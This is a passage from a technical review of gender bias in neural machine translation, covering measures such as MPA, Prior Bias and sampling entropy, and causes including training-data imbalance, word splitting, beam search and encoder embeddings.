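MPA does not show whether a model defaults to the masculine or whether the feminine noun is missing or rare. None of the three encoder-decoder models produced *la meccanica* for a mechanic called "she", which fits both explanations. TowerInstruct used a feminine noun for 40.9 percent of the women in stereotypically male jobs, against 8.4 percent for TowerBase, so Italian must have usable feminine nouns for many of the jobs that TowerBase translated with masculine nouns. TowerBase may still have given those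 feminine nouns a low probability because they are rare in its training text.

### Prior Bias

Manna and colleagues measured the default directly by replacing WinoMT's gendered pronouns with "they" and "them", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". Masculine and feminine translations of "developer" are then equally correct. Prior Bias is the split between masculine and feminine nouns among the translations whose gender the software can identify. The masculine share was 85.3 percent for Llama 2, 85.6 percent for TowerBase and 75.2 percent for TowerInstruct.

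The sentences in this design contain no "she", so failed coreference cannot explain the surplus of masculine translations. The design also leaves out the unreadable translations. Possible causes still include the Italian convention of using the masculine for a person of unknown gender, the scarcity of feminine nouns, and the greater frequency of masculine forms in training text.

Prior Bias, like the Korean index, uses only totals, which makes stereotypes hard to see. A system that followed stereotypes perfectly would score 50:50 on a list with equal numbers of stereotypically male and female jobs, and its score would change with the mix of jobs on the list.

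Prior Bias does fit the results for pairs well, at least for Llama 2. When Llama 2 got only one sentence in a pair right, it was the "he" sentence 85 percent of the time, and its translations of sentences with "they" were masculine equally often. Llama 2 seems to fall back on the same preference when there is no gendered pronoun and when there is one but it has no effect. For TowerInstruct the two figures are further apart, at 68 and 75 percent.

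Manna and colleagues link instruction tuning, the extra training that turned TowerBase into TowerInstruct, both to stronger use of the pronoun and to a weaker masculine default. The second change could produce a higher MPA without the first. Suppose the log-odds of a masculine noun are the sum of three parts:

- a masculine default of 1,
- plus 0.5 for a male job or minus 0.5 for a female job,
- plus 0.8 for "he" or minus 0.8 for "she".

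The system writes the masculine noun if the sum is above zero. A male job gives 2.3 with "he" and 0.7 with "she", so the noun is masculine both times. A female job gives 1.3 with "he" and −0.3 with "she", so the noun changes with the pronoun. Only the pairs with female jobs are accurate, so MPA is 50 percent. If the default drops to 0 and nothing else changes, the noun follows the pronoun for both kinds of job, and MPA is 100 percent.

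The real models show a weaker version of this pattern. Female jobs made up 77.4 percent of TowerBase's accurate pairs and 50.4 percent of TowerInstruct's. Manna and colleagues found a similar excess in the encoder-decoder models, up to 82.3 percent for OPUS-MT, and inferred that feminine pronouns work only where the stereotype is already feminine. In the illustration, however, the excess comes from the default alone, because "he" and "she" have equally strong effects.

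### What attention weights can show

Both studies by Manna and colleagues also examined the models' attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every available position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. In the 2026 study, Manna and colleagues measured how much weight the pronoun "she" or "her" received as the model wrote the Italian noun and its article.

Two attention heads in layer 15 gave unusually high weight to the pronoun when the model was writing the noun for the person the pronoun referred to. The weights were 0.11 and 0.12 in Llama 2, 0.17 and 0.16 in TowerBase, and 0.19 and 0.16 in TowerInstruct. They were at most 0.04 when the model was writing the noun for the other person in the sentence. These heads therefore give weight to the pronoun mainly when it refers to the person whose noun comes next, which is evidence that the models had linked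 the pronoun to that person in these sentences.

More attention to the pronoun did not by itself improve the translations. Most of the increase in attention came between Llama 2 and TowerBase, but their MPA and Prior Bias are nearly the same. The translations improved greatly with TowerInstruct, although attention to the pronoun rose only slightly. This would make sense if TowerBase already had access to the pronoun but its masculine default was too strong, as in the calculation above.

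The analysis can't confirm that, because it covers only the pairs that the models translated correctly, 195 for each model. In a failed pair, the pronoun may have received little weight, or it may have received as much as in an accurate pair without overriding the model's default gender. Comparing accurate and failed pairs would help separate these cases. Attention weights are also correlational evidence, as Manna and colleagues acknowledge, because a head can give weight to a pronoun without affecting the noun. In the 2025 study, they suggested activation patching as a causal test. It copies internal vectors from a model's run on the "she" sentence into its run on the "he" sentence to see whether the noun changes gender.

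### A newer and larger model

The low MPA scores are for small open models from 2023 and 2024, each with seven billion parameters. These models are far from the strongest systems of late 2026, for which no MPA scores seem to have been published.

In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) tested Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, on the masculine and feminine versions of Wikipedia sentences in *MT-GenEval*. Averaged over eight languages, Gemma's official gender accuracy was 72.8 percent. However, the official metric accepts any translation that contains no word of the wrong gender, even an empty one. Merx and colleagues also calculated a strict accuracy, which requires at least one word of the correct gender, and Gemma scored 59.2 percent.

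Both scores are also somewhat too low because the metric flags any word that occurs only in the reference translation for the other gender. It counted *le* in *le 17 mars* ("17 March") as a masculine error because the correct reference had *du 17 mars*.

Merx and colleagues then added an instruction that stated the person's gender, although the sentence already contained a gender cue. Strict accuracy rose from 59.2 to 65.2 percent and official accuracy from 72.8 to 79.3 percent. The share of translations flagged for a wrong gender thus fell from 27.2 to 20.7 percent, which left about three quarters of the flags in place. Like the results with tags in OPUS-MT, this suggests that overlooking the cue explains only a minority of the errors. False flags and a failure to carry the gender through every article, adjective and verb could explain much of the rest.

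When the only gender cue was in the previous sentence, the instruction made a much larger difference. Strict accuracy was 47.0 percent for the sentence alone, 67.5 percent when Gemma could use the surrounding text, and 72.9 percent with an instruction that stated the gender. A missing cue is therefore a major cause of errors in these sentences.

### Many translations of the same sentence

The tests described so far use one translation per sentence, which hides how close the model came to choosing the other gender. In their 2025 study, Staliūnaitė and colleagues instead drew 128 random translations of each WinoMT sentence from OPUS-MT and M2M100, in Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian. They reasoned that an unbiased model should be confident about gender when the sentence uses "he" or "she" and uncertain when it uses "they".

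They measured uncertainty by entropy, the average surprisal of the sampled translations. The surprisal of a translation *y* is high when the other samples *y′* are unlike it:

$$I(y) = -\log \mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[S(y,y')\right], \qquad H = \mathbb{E}_y\left[I(y)\right]$$

A separate model uses sentence embeddings to calculate *S*, the similarity of two translations on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simpler version, gender entropy, *S* is 1 if the noun has the same gender in both translations and 0 if it doesn't. Gender entropy is 0 if all 128 nouns are masculine and highest if half are masculine and half feminine.

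Two comparisons turn these quantities into measures of bias. Relative surprisal compares a translation that has the correct gender with one that has the wrong gender:

$$\Delta I = \frac{I(y_{\text{correct}}) - I(y_{\text{incorrect}})}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(I(y_{\text{correct}}) + I(y_{\text{incorrect}})\right)}$$

Relative entropy compares sentences that specify gender with those that don't:

$$\Delta H = \frac{H_{\text{unambiguous}} - H_{\text{ambiguous}}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H_{\text{unambiguous}} + H_{\text{ambiguous}}\right)}$$

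For an unbiased model, the correct gender should be less surprising than the wrong one, and "they" should produce more variety than "he" or "she". Both measures should therefore be negative.

### The mechanic in 128 translations

The sentence about a mechanic who called to say that the repair was complete shows what sampling adds. Staliūnaitė and colleagues translated it with OPUS-MT and with a debiased version, in which the encoder's embeddings of occupation words had their gender component removed. These are the numbers of feminine mechanics among the 128 translations:

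| Language and pronoun | Original OPUS-MT | Debiased OPUS-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, "she" | 43 | 55 |
| Spanish, "they" | 0 | 0 |
| Ukrainian, "she" | 72 | 128 |
| Ukrainian, "they" | 0 | 128 |

In Spanish, the original model produced *la mecánica* in a third of the translations with "she" and in none with "they". The pronoun evidently had an effect, and the model could produce the feminine noun, so neither a complete failure of coreference nor a missing word can explain why most of the translations were masculine. Someone who checked only one translation for each pronoun would probably have found a masculine mechanic both times and concluded that "she" had no effect.

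The Ukrainian result shows why a debiasing method shouldn't be judged only by sentences with "she". After debiasing, the model made the mechanic feminine in all 128 translations with "she", up from 72, but it also did so every time with "they". It had acquired a feminine default for this word. The relative entropy score correctly counts that default as bias, whereas gender accuracy on the "she" sentence would be perfect.

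Entropy can also mislead if one looks at a single sentence. In Spanish, the increase from 43 to 55 feminine nouns means the model was right more often, but it also brought the split closer to even and so raised the entropy, which indicates less certainty.

The zeros may also be misleading. In the 2026 version of the study, Staliūnaitė and colleagues report a sampling cut-off of 0.2, which normally removes any next word piece with a probability below 20 percent. If they used the same setting for these counts, there could be zero feminine nouns even when their probability was 15 percent, and a jump from 0 to 128 could exaggerate the change in the underlying probabilities.

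### Translation quality and uncertainty

Across the 12 combinations of model and language, relative surprisal tended to be lower where gender accuracy was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Staliūnaitė and colleagues then compared the bias measures with translation quality, as measured by COMET, and concluded that better models tend to be less biased on sentences that specify gender, but not on ambiguous ones.

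The first half of that conclusion is based largely on differences between languages. The Spanish and French models had higher gender accuracy than the Ukrainian and Russian ones, and mostly higher COMET scores. But within each language, M2M100 scored at least 10 COMET points below OPUS-MT, and its gender accuracy was higher than OPUS-MT's in Spanish and Ukrainian, lower in French and about the same in Russian. Languages also differ in how many feminine job titles they have, which affects gender accuracy regardless of model quality.

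The second half is better supported, although the results depend on the type of entropy. By the similarity-based measure, all the Spanish and French models varied less with "they" than with "he" and "she", the opposite of what an unbiased model should do. All the Ukrainian models and two of the three Russian ones varied more, as they should. By gender entropy, however, all 12 models varied less with "they". In the original OPUS-MT model for Ukrainian, switching from "he" and "she" to "they" raised similarity-based entropy from 1.96 to 2.16 but lowered gender entropy from 0.20 to 0.14, so the extra variety must have come mostly from something other than the gender of the noun.

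Some of that variety may still concern gender. In the Russian courier example, where the noun was masculine and the verb sometimes feminine, gender entropy was 0.00 and the similarity-based measure was 0.65, because only the similarity-based measure reflects the verb. But that measure also reflects differences in wording unrelated to gender, so gender entropy is the safer measure for the noun. The gender entropy results show no sign that higher translation quality helps. In French, Ukrainian and Russian, OPUS-MT had the higher COMET score and also the larger relative drop in gender entropy when the pronoun was "they".

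COMET scores were more informative within a model. In the Ukrainian and Russian models, the highest-scoring translations tended to show the expected extra uncertainty for "they" most clearly. When a model garbles a sentence, its uncertainty can vary for many reasons, so comparing its best translations removes some of that noise.

Low entropy with "they" shows that a model prefers one gender, but not why. A model that makes every nurse feminine and every mechanic masculine has a gender entropy of zero for both jobs, and so does a model that makes everyone masculine. Consistently masculine translations can also be ordinary grammar in Spanish or French, which use the masculine for people of unspecified gender. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that masculine cues generally made the translations more uniform, while feminine cues made them more varied. This suggests a masculine default, because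 a masculine cue reinforces the gender the model would probably have chosen anyway and a feminine cue works against it.

Rare feminine forms remain a problem for all of these designs. OPUS-MT never produced a feminine form of "mechanic" in Russian, even when the English sentence used "she", and debiasing made no notable difference. Changing the pronoun cannot show whether the model ignored "she" or lacked a suitable feminine noun. Distinguishing the two would require occupations whose feminine forms are about as common in the training text as their masculine ones.

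## Training data, word splitting and search as causes

Most occupations have a feminine form that is less common in text than the masculine one. Iluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, searched about a million sentences for the German names of 40 occupations and found 1,351 feminine forms and nearly ten times as many masculine ones. A model trained on such text gets far fewer examples of *Ärztin* (a female doctor) than of *Arzt* (a male one), so it may give *Ärztin* a low probability even after "she". Word splitting may also break the rarer word into more pieces. Because the system searches for the most probable translation, a form that is only slightly less probable may never appear in the output.

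### Pieces and frequency

A translation model has a fixed vocabulary of word pieces. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into these pieces, usually keeps a common word whole and splits a rarer one into several. Iluz and colleagues suspected that models are more likely to produce nouns with fewer pieces, which would be a technical reason for their bias towards masculine forms.

For each of three languages, three native speakers translated the 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women, into pairs of masculine and feminine nouns. This gave 67 pairs in German, 45 in Spanish and 54 in Hebrew. The tokenizers of OPUS-MT and mBART50 split the feminine nouns into more pieces than the masculine ones. They also split nouns that contradict a stereotype into more pieces than nouns that match one, though the difference was smaller.

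Word splitting correlated with translation errors. Iluz and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each noun in OPUS-MT's translations of WinoMT. The more extra pieces the anti-stereotypical noun of a pair had, the further its F1 tended to fall below its partner's. The correlation was 0.37 in German, 0.37 in Spanish and 0.41 in Hebrew, all statistically significant. When masculine nouns were compared with feminine ones, the correlations were 0.25, 0.21 and 0.11, and none was significant. Judging by the p-values, these figures rest on about 47, 37 and 40 pairs, fewer than the lists contain, presumably because some nouns never appeared in the translations.

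Rare nouns tend to have more pieces and to be harder to learn, so word frequency could produce this correlation even if splitting had no effect. Iluz and colleagues therefore tested whether F1 still depends on the number of pieces once frequency is fixed. They used a conditional version of the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which looks for a trend across ordered groups, here nouns with one piece, two pieces and so on. The standard test compares every noun with every noun that has more pieces and counts how often the one with fewer pieces has the higher F1. If splitting made no difference, this would happen about half the time. The conditional version compares only nouns of similar frequency.

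Iluz and colleagues found no significant trend in German (p = 0.78), Spanish (p = 0.62) or Hebrew (p = 0.39), and concluded that word splitting contributes little once frequency is known.

With so few words, that result can rule out a strong effect but not a modest one. An ordinary correlation test would detect a true correlation of 0.2 only about a quarter of the time with 45 pairs, and a little over a third of the time with 67. Counting the two nouns of a pair separately gives more data, but comparing only nouns of similar frequency offsets some of that gain. Also, before frequency was taken into account, the number of pieces and F1 were significantly correlated only in German, so Spanish and Hebrew had no significant correlation for frequency to explain.

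The frequencies are estimates too. Iluz and colleagues did not have OPUS-MT's exact training text, so they counted words in OPUS-100, a sample of the collection that text came from. The German feminine nouns occur about 20 times each on average, and counts that small are unreliable. But this probably doesn't explain the null result. The number of pieces a word is split into also reflects how common it is, so a poor measure of frequency should make splitting look more important than it is, yet the result was still null.

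### Changing how words are split

Comparing words within one model doesn't show whether splitting them differently would make the model less biased. *How to Split* (Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues, 2021) compared five splitting methods in speech translation systems trained on the same recorded talks. Byte-pair encoding, the standard method, merges the character strings that occur together most often. Where the sentence contained a gender cue such as "she", splitting every word into single characters instead raised accuracy on feminine words from 61.2 to 65.9 percent in French and from 60.3 to 64.7 percent in Italian. Accuracy on masculine words hardly changed in French and rose by 2.5 points in Italian. BLEU fell by 1.4 points in French and 0.6 in Italian.

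The training data were identical, so word frequency can't explain the improvement. Having fewer pieces can't explain it either, since splitting words into single characters gives the most pieces possible. Gaido and colleagues suggest that the position of the cuts matters. Byte-pair encoding splits the French *adoptée* ("adopted", feminine) into *adop-tée*, while another method produces *adop-t-é-e*, which makes the feminine *-e* a separate piece. A model could learn to use that *-e* from every feminine word in the data, including common ones. This explanation is only a plausible guess, based on reading 50 translations per system. It also may not apply to written text, because Iluz and colleagues cite a study of text translation into Czech and German that found about the same bias with characters as with word pieces.

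The two studies are compatible. Words split into more pieces may do no worse than equally rare words split into fewer, even though a splitting method that separates gender endings improves the translation of feminine forms in general.

### Training on balanced sentences

Iluz and colleagues also fine-tuned OPUS-MT on equal numbers of "He is the [profession]" and "She is the [profession]" sentences, paired with their translations. They updated only the embedding layer, and the training took about ten minutes.

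| Language | Version | Gender accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Original | 62.2 | 9.6 | 12.5 | 31.4 |
| German | Tuned | 67.1 | −2.9 | 21.5 | 31.3 |
| Spanish | Original | 56.3 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 42.8 |
| Spanish | Tuned | 58.9 | 10.9 | 20.0 | 42.0 |
| Hebrew | Original | 52.1 | 12.3 | 40.4 | 36.0 |
| Hebrew | Tuned | 54.0 | 7.8 | 35.1 | 35.8 |

The advantage for men shrank in all three languages and slightly reversed in German, but the stereotype gap grew in German and Spanish. The new sentences can't have taught the model a stereotype, because every occupation appeared equally often with "he" and "she". A weaker masculine default is enough to explain the larger gap, even if the stereotype is no stronger. Suppose that the log-odds of a masculine noun start at 1.5 and that the pronoun and the stereotype each add or subtract 0.5. Accuracy is then 65 percent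 on stereotypical sentences and 50 percent on the others. If the default drops to 0 and nothing else changes, accuracy is 73 and 50 percent, so the gap grows from 15 to 23 points.

In German, one measure of bias nearly vanished while the other almost doubled, which a single "gender bias" score would hide. The masculine default and stereotype reliance can respond differently to the same treatment. The result also doesn't show that the default came from the embeddings, because adjusting one part of a model can compensate for a fault in another.

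Iluz and colleagues also tried adding all the occupation nouns to the vocabulary so that the tokenizer would not split them. Compared with tuning alone, this raised accuracy by 0.7 points in German but lowered it in Spanish and Hebrew, and BLEU fell in all three languages. This is a rather harsh test of unsplit words, because the model could learn the new vocabulary entries only from the short template sentences.

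Saunders and Byrne tuned all of their model's parameters on the 388 balanced sentences mentioned earlier. German accuracy rose from 60.1 to 78.3 percent, Spanish from 49.6 to 68.6 and Hebrew from 51.3 to 65.7. The stereotype gap fell from 13.4 to 6.5 points in German and from 26.4 to 20.2 in Hebrew, so balanced data does not always widen it. The larger gains in accuracy suggest that this training strengthened the link between pronoun and noun and also weakened the default.

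General translation quality fell by about one to two BLEU points. When Saunders and Byrne continued training until the model had fitted the 388 sentences closely, German accuracy reached 85.3 percent but BLEU fell from 42.7 to 36.5. The survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes how to limit such forgetting by mixing ordinary sentences into the balanced ones.

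In a control experiment, Saunders and Byrne removed every occupation that occurs in WinoMT from the tuning set and replaced them with sentences like "The tall woman finished her work". Accuracy still rose to 71.2 percent in German, 64.1 in Spanish and 56.5 in Hebrew. Since the tuning set no longer contained the test occupations, the model must in many cases have already learned their feminine nouns, and tuning only made it more likely to use them. In Hebrew, where the original training set was tiny, most of the improvement depended on including the occupations, which suggests that the model lacked vocabulary.

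Balancing a large corpus automatically worked less well. Saunders and Byrne swapped words like "he" and "she" in English training sentences and had the original model translate the results. Adding these to the unswapped sentences raised German accuracy only to 64.0 percent and lowered Hebrew accuracy to 48.3 percent. The English sentences had equal numbers of men and women, but the original model had translated many of the women as men.

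### What the search leaves out

A decoder gives probabilities, and a search procedure turns them into one translation. The usual procedure, beam search, keeps a few of the most probable partial translations at each step and outputs the best complete one. If "he" has a probability of 60 percent and "she" 40 percent, random sampling writes "she" two times in five, but beam search never does.

Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, compared sampling and beam search for German-to-English translation. Where the reference translation had "she", sampling produced it 35 percent of the time and beam search only 4 percent. But beam search gives much higher BLEU scores, so to compare the methods at equal quality, they used a fully trained model for sampling and one trained for only a third of a pass through the data for beam search. Some of the missing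 "she" may therefore be due to the beam search model's shorter training.

Their results for fully trained models are more convincing. Moving from sampling towards search increased the share of male pronouns in English translations, but the share of *sie* in German ones. *Sie* means "they" and "you" as well as "she", which makes it more common in the training text than *er* ("he"). Search favours the more common word, whatever its gender, and a stereotype about women could hardly explain the increase in *sie*.

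The feminine translation may still be near the top of the model's list. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, took the 20 best translations of each WinoMT sentence and picked one in which the noun had the right gender, if there was one. They changed nothing in the model:

| Target language | Most probable translation: accuracy (%) | Best gender match among 20 (%) | Best gender match among gender variants (%) |
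|---|---|---|---|
| German | 59.0 | 74.3 | 84.2 |
| Spanish | 46.4 | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Hebrew | 46.8 | 59.3 | 65.3 |

For the last column, a program listed versions of the model's translation with different genders, and the model ranked them. This helps because the translations in an ordinary list of the model's best often differ in other ways but not in the gender in question. For "The broker called the client because she had new stocks to recommend", all four of the best German translations had a male broker, *der Makler*. Among the gender variants, the female form, *die Maklerin*, ranked third.

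The middle column is better evidence of what the model can produce unaided. More than a third of the German errors had a correctly gendered alternative among the 20 best translations, as did about a third of the Spanish errors and a quarter of the Hebrew ones. These figures are probably a little too high, because the selection used automatic word matching, which can count a wrong translation as correct.

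Such cases are errors of preference as far as vocabulary is concerned, because the model had the right word and ranked it too low. But a model that ignored the pronoun could also list *die Maklerin*, and would list it for a male broker too. Saunders and colleagues supplied the correct gender from outside the translation model, either by giving it to their selection program or by having a separate coreference model work it out. To show that the translation model used "she", we would need to find that *Maklerin* ranks higher after "she" than after "he". The sampled Spanish translations of the mechanic sentence provide similar evidence, since the feminine noun appeared with "she" but never with "they".

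Even then, "preference" is a slightly misleading word. When a pronoun raises the probability of the feminine noun but leaves it below that of the masculine one, the model has given the cue too little weight. A competent translator treats "she" as decisive, whatever the usual gender of mechanics. The model's error is therefore a mistake about how language works, even if it has learned both the feminine noun and its link to the pronoun. Whether it has learned the noun still matters for the remedy, because a better search or a few hundred balanced sentences can bring out a form that the model ranks second, but not one that it has never learned or, as with some Polish occupations, one that hardly exists.

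### Is unbalanced data an alternative to social bias?

Iluz and colleagues call the imbalance of gender forms in the training data the key source of gender bias. Even if the model errs because it has seen too few examples of rare words, their rarity can have social causes. In the argument about splitting, frequency was a confound, a common cause of extra pieces and errors. Between society and the model, it is often a mediator, a step by which one affects the other. For example, *Mechanikerin* may be rare because few women become mechanics, or because people seldom write about those who do. In either case, society influences the model through the word's rarity, so holding frequency fixed would remove the effect that one wanted to measure.

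Occupational segregation, the division of jobs between men and women, explains only part of the imbalance. It should make feminine forms rare for mechanics and masculine forms rare for nurses. Half of the occupations on the list were mostly women's jobs, so these effects should have roughly cancelled out, unless people write far more about men's jobs. A ratio of almost ten to one suggests that masculine generics, the use of masculine nouns for mixed groups and people of unknown gender, also contributed strongly. They lower the share of feminine forms in every occupation, which favours a general masculine default over stereotypes about particular jobs. One can object to the convention as sexist, but learning it does not in itself teach a model that mechanics are men.

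In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence that models learn this general surplus more than how often each word appears in each gender. They studied speech translation of words that describe the speaker. For "I have become a student", for example, Italian needs *diventato* for a man and *diventata* for a woman. When their main model chose a feminine form, that form was the rarer of the two in the training data in 86 to 92 percent of cases, depending on the language. They conclude that the model does not simply repeat the more frequent gender of each word.

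That conclusion holds, but word frequency may still have a weaker influence. Feminine forms are rarer for nearly all of these words, so any model that recognises women's voices will often choose the rarer form. In Spanish, the model chose the feminine for 52 percent of the words whose feminine form was more common and 44 percent of the others. The figures were 58 and 41 percent in French, and 48 and 42 percent in Italian. These percentages are calculated from Conti and colleagues' counts.

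Conti and colleagues then replaced the information from the recording with zeros, to see what the decoder would predict without it. It gave the masculine form 74 to 81 percent of the probability on average, compared with a masculine share of 68 to 71 percent in the training data. The decoder apparently exaggerated the imbalance, but it never received such input in training and may behave unusually with it.

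Developers also choose which texts to use, and that choice can matter more than the overall number of men and women in them. Saunders and Byrne counted English training sentences with male words such as "he" and with female words such as "she", and compared the ratio with the genders in their models' WinoMT translations:

| Target language | Training text | Male to female sentences | Masculine to feminine translations |
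|---|---|---|---|
| German | Mostly news-task data | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Spanish | United Nations documents | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Hebrew | TED talks | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The most balanced corpus produced the most masculine translations. The languages and the amounts of text also differ, so the corpus is not the only possible explanation. But when Saunders and Byrne read the documents, they found a likely reason. Much of the female vocabulary came from phrases like "empower women" and "violence against women", which give a model many examples of the word for "women" but almost none of the word for a female engineer.

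## Gender in the embeddings of translation models

A translation model may produce a masculine noun because of its training text, its search or its embeddings, and the cause is rarely clear from the translation alone. Some researchers have therefore examined the embeddings directly. They either train a second program to predict a person's gender from the vectors, or remove gender information from the vectors and check whether the translations change.

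### Reading gender from a vector

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, studied ELMo, an early language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. They collected sentences in which an occupation and a gendered word refer to the same person, such as "the engineer went back to her home", and added a copy of each with the gendered words swapped. They then trained a classifier to predict whether the person was a man or a woman from the vector for the occupation word. On new sentences, it correctly classified 95.1 percent of the men and 80.6 percent of the women.

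Zhao and colleagues count this difference as bias because ELMo seems to represent women's gender less accurately than men's. ELMo's training text also has more than three times as many male pronouns as female ones. But the sample is small: the classifier was right on 59 of 62 sentences for men and 50 of 62 for women. These results also depend on the classifier's threshold between "man" and "woman". Shifting it toward "man" would classify more women correctly and fewer men, without any change in the vectors. The overall accuracy, 88 percent, is a safer measure of how much gender information the vectors contain.

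In the same study, Zhao and colleagues compared the vectors of occupation words in 400 sentences with those in the swapped versions, and found two main directions related to gender. The first, which they call contextual gender, separates sentences about men from sentences about women. The second, occupational gender, separates occupations such as lawyer and developer from occupations such as cashier and nurse, whatever the pronoun. A translator needs contextual gender to translate "mechanic" as *la meccanica* when the pronoun is "she", whereas occupational gender reflects the stereotype.

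### When gender information helps

*Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* uses nearly the same measurement but treats a high score as desirable. Two of its researchers, Basta and Costa-jussà, had earlier taken gender information in the vectors of neutral occupation words as a sign of bias. For translation, they argue that this information is useful because a system needs the person's gender to choose the right noun.

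They compared three designs. A bilingual system translates from English into only one language. A shared system has one encoder and one decoder for all languages. A language-specific system has a separate encoder and decoder for each language, so everything it translates from English passes through the same English encoder. The training text came mostly from the European Parliament, plus another million sentence pairs for Russian.

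The classifier learned from 1,000 WinoMT sentences and predicted gender in the other 2,888. It used the encoder's vector for the occupation or, in a separate test, for the word "the". Since "the" has no gender of its own, any gender information in its vector must come from the rest of the sentence. The language-specific encoder's vectors contained more gender information than the shared encoder's in both tests. Its translations were also more accurate in three of the four languages:

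| Target language | Bilingual: accuracy (%) | ΔS | Shared: accuracy (%) | ΔS | Language-specific: accuracy (%) | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 64.1 | 8.3 | 51.7 | 6.8 | 65.5 | 8.1 |
| Spanish | 46.0 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 6.8 | 57.9 | 21.5 |
| French | 42.2 | 14.2 | 43.7 | 2.3 | 49.1 | 11.4 |
| Russian | 35.5 | 4.1 | 35.4 | 6.3 | 32.1 | 11.6 |

By ΔS, the shared system looks less stereotyped in every language. In Spanish, this is partly because it defaults strongly to the masculine, as zlabs-nlp's Polish system does. The shared system's ΔG in Spanish was 43.4, compared with 14.6 for the language-specific system.

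A simple illustration shows how one measurement can support opposite conclusions. Suppose the part of an occupation's vector that concerns gender is

$$g = s + c\,p$$

where *s* is the occupation's stereotype, *p* is +1 for "he" and −1 for "she", and *c* is how strongly the pronoun affects the vector. For a mechanic with *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.3, *g* is 0.8 after "he" and 0.2 after "she", so both fall on the masculine side. With *c* = 0.8, the values are 1.3 and −0.3, and a decoder can tell the two apart. The classifiers in both studies had to predict the gender of a particular person, and each occupation appeared with both genders. Their accuracy therefore mostly reflects *c*, which a translator needs. A WEAT score for the same occupations would reflect *s*.

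Gender information in the encoder is not enough for a correct translation. The language-specific system's German and Russian decoders receive vectors from the same English encoder, but accuracy was 65.5 percent in German and 32.1 percent in Russian. That difference must come from the decoders, the languages or the scoring.

Adding Russian to the training data also changed accuracy but had little effect on the classifier's results. The language-specific system's German accuracy rose from 56.3 to 65.5 percent, and the shared system's Spanish accuracy fell from 51.7 to 44.8 percent, but the classifier's scores changed by at most about 3 percent. The researchers attribute the change in accuracy to attention. After Russian was added, the shared decoder focused more on the English "the", whose vector contained little gender information in that system. Their explanation is based on the first 100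 WinoMT sentences, and the correlation doesn't show that attention caused the errors.

They also report that every occupation their systems often mistranslated appears among the classifiers' most frequent errors. This is weak evidence of a link, because they list the top 20 errors for each of 16 classifiers, and together these lists cover nearly all of WinoMT's 40 stereotyped occupations.

### Separating context from stereotype

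Lee, Koh and colleagues (2023), in *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested contextual and stereotyped gender separately. They put 40 occupations, half stereotypically male and half stereotypically female, into "He is …" and "She is …" sentences and took the encoder's vectors for the occupation words. A clustering program then divided the vectors into two groups without any information about gender. Groups that matched the pronouns would indicate that contextual gender was prominent in the vectors, while groups that matched the stereotypes would indicate that occupational gender was.

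In the original model, SMaLL-100, the groups matched neither. The vectors may still contain stereotypes, because the program separates vectors by their largest differences. The occupations differ mostly in meaning, so the program could easily miss a smaller difference due to gender. SMaLL-100 was also a poor model for finding stereotypes, because its ΔS was only 9.9. NLLB-200 had a ΔS of 24.5, but the clustering test did not include it.

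Lee and colleagues suspected that translation models make gender errors because their encoders contain too little contextual gender. They therefore trained the encoder to make its vectors more similar for sentences about people of the same gender, and less similar for sentences about people of different genders. For a sentence with vector *h_i*, the training minimises

$$L_i = -\sum_{h^+ \in H_i^+} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{h^* \in H_i^+ \cup H_i^-}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h^*)/\tau)}$$

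where *H_i⁺* contains vectors for the same gender, *H_i⁻* contains vectors for the other gender, sim is the cosine, and the constant *τ* controls how sharply the formula distinguishes between degrees of similarity. The training data had equal numbers of English sentences with male and with female words. To preserve translation quality, the model also continued to practise ordinary translation into German.

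After training, the two clusters in SMaLL-100 matched "he" and "she" well. The average distance between vectors for the two pronouns rose from 0.19 to 0.59. Gender accuracy rose in all three models that the researchers trained, and the stereotype gap shrank. These are averages over WinoMT's ten languages, with BLEU for translation quality on a separate test:

| Model | Accuracy before → after (%) | ΔS before → after | BLEU before → after |
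|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL-100 | 46.2 → 67.4 | 9.9 → 6.4 | 33.0 → 33.0 |
| M2M-100 | 49.7 → 71.4 | 18.2 → 7.3 | 35.5 → 34.9 |
| NLLB-200 | 61.7 → 78.2 | 24.5 → 6.1 | 40.5 → 40.0 |

Two further experiments suggest that many errors originate in the encoder. When Lee and colleagues used only the formula above, which changes only the encoder, SMaLL-100's accuracy still rose to 63.5 percent, achieving about four fifths of the full gain. They also replaced German with Turkish in the training. Turkish has no grammatical gender, so the Turkish sentences could not teach the model feminine nouns in other languages. Accuracy still improved in every language tested and averaged only 3.6 points lower than after training with German.

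SMaLL-100 must therefore have been able to produce many of the feminine nouns that it had failed to use. These results also show that adding gender information to the embeddings can reduce a stereotype gap. In the illustration above, this corresponds to raising *c* until the pronoun outweighs the stereotype, while keeping *s* the same.

### Debiased embeddings in a translation system

Most attempts to fix embeddings take the opposite approach and remove gender from them. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019), in *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, describe theirs as the first use of such debiasing in machine translation. They trained English–Spanish systems that started with one of three sets of ready-made word embeddings. GloVe, a standard method, learns vectors from how often words occur near each other. Hard-Debiased GloVe removes gender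 from the GloVe vectors of words that should be neutral. GN-GloVe confines gender to certain numbers in each vector while learning the embeddings.

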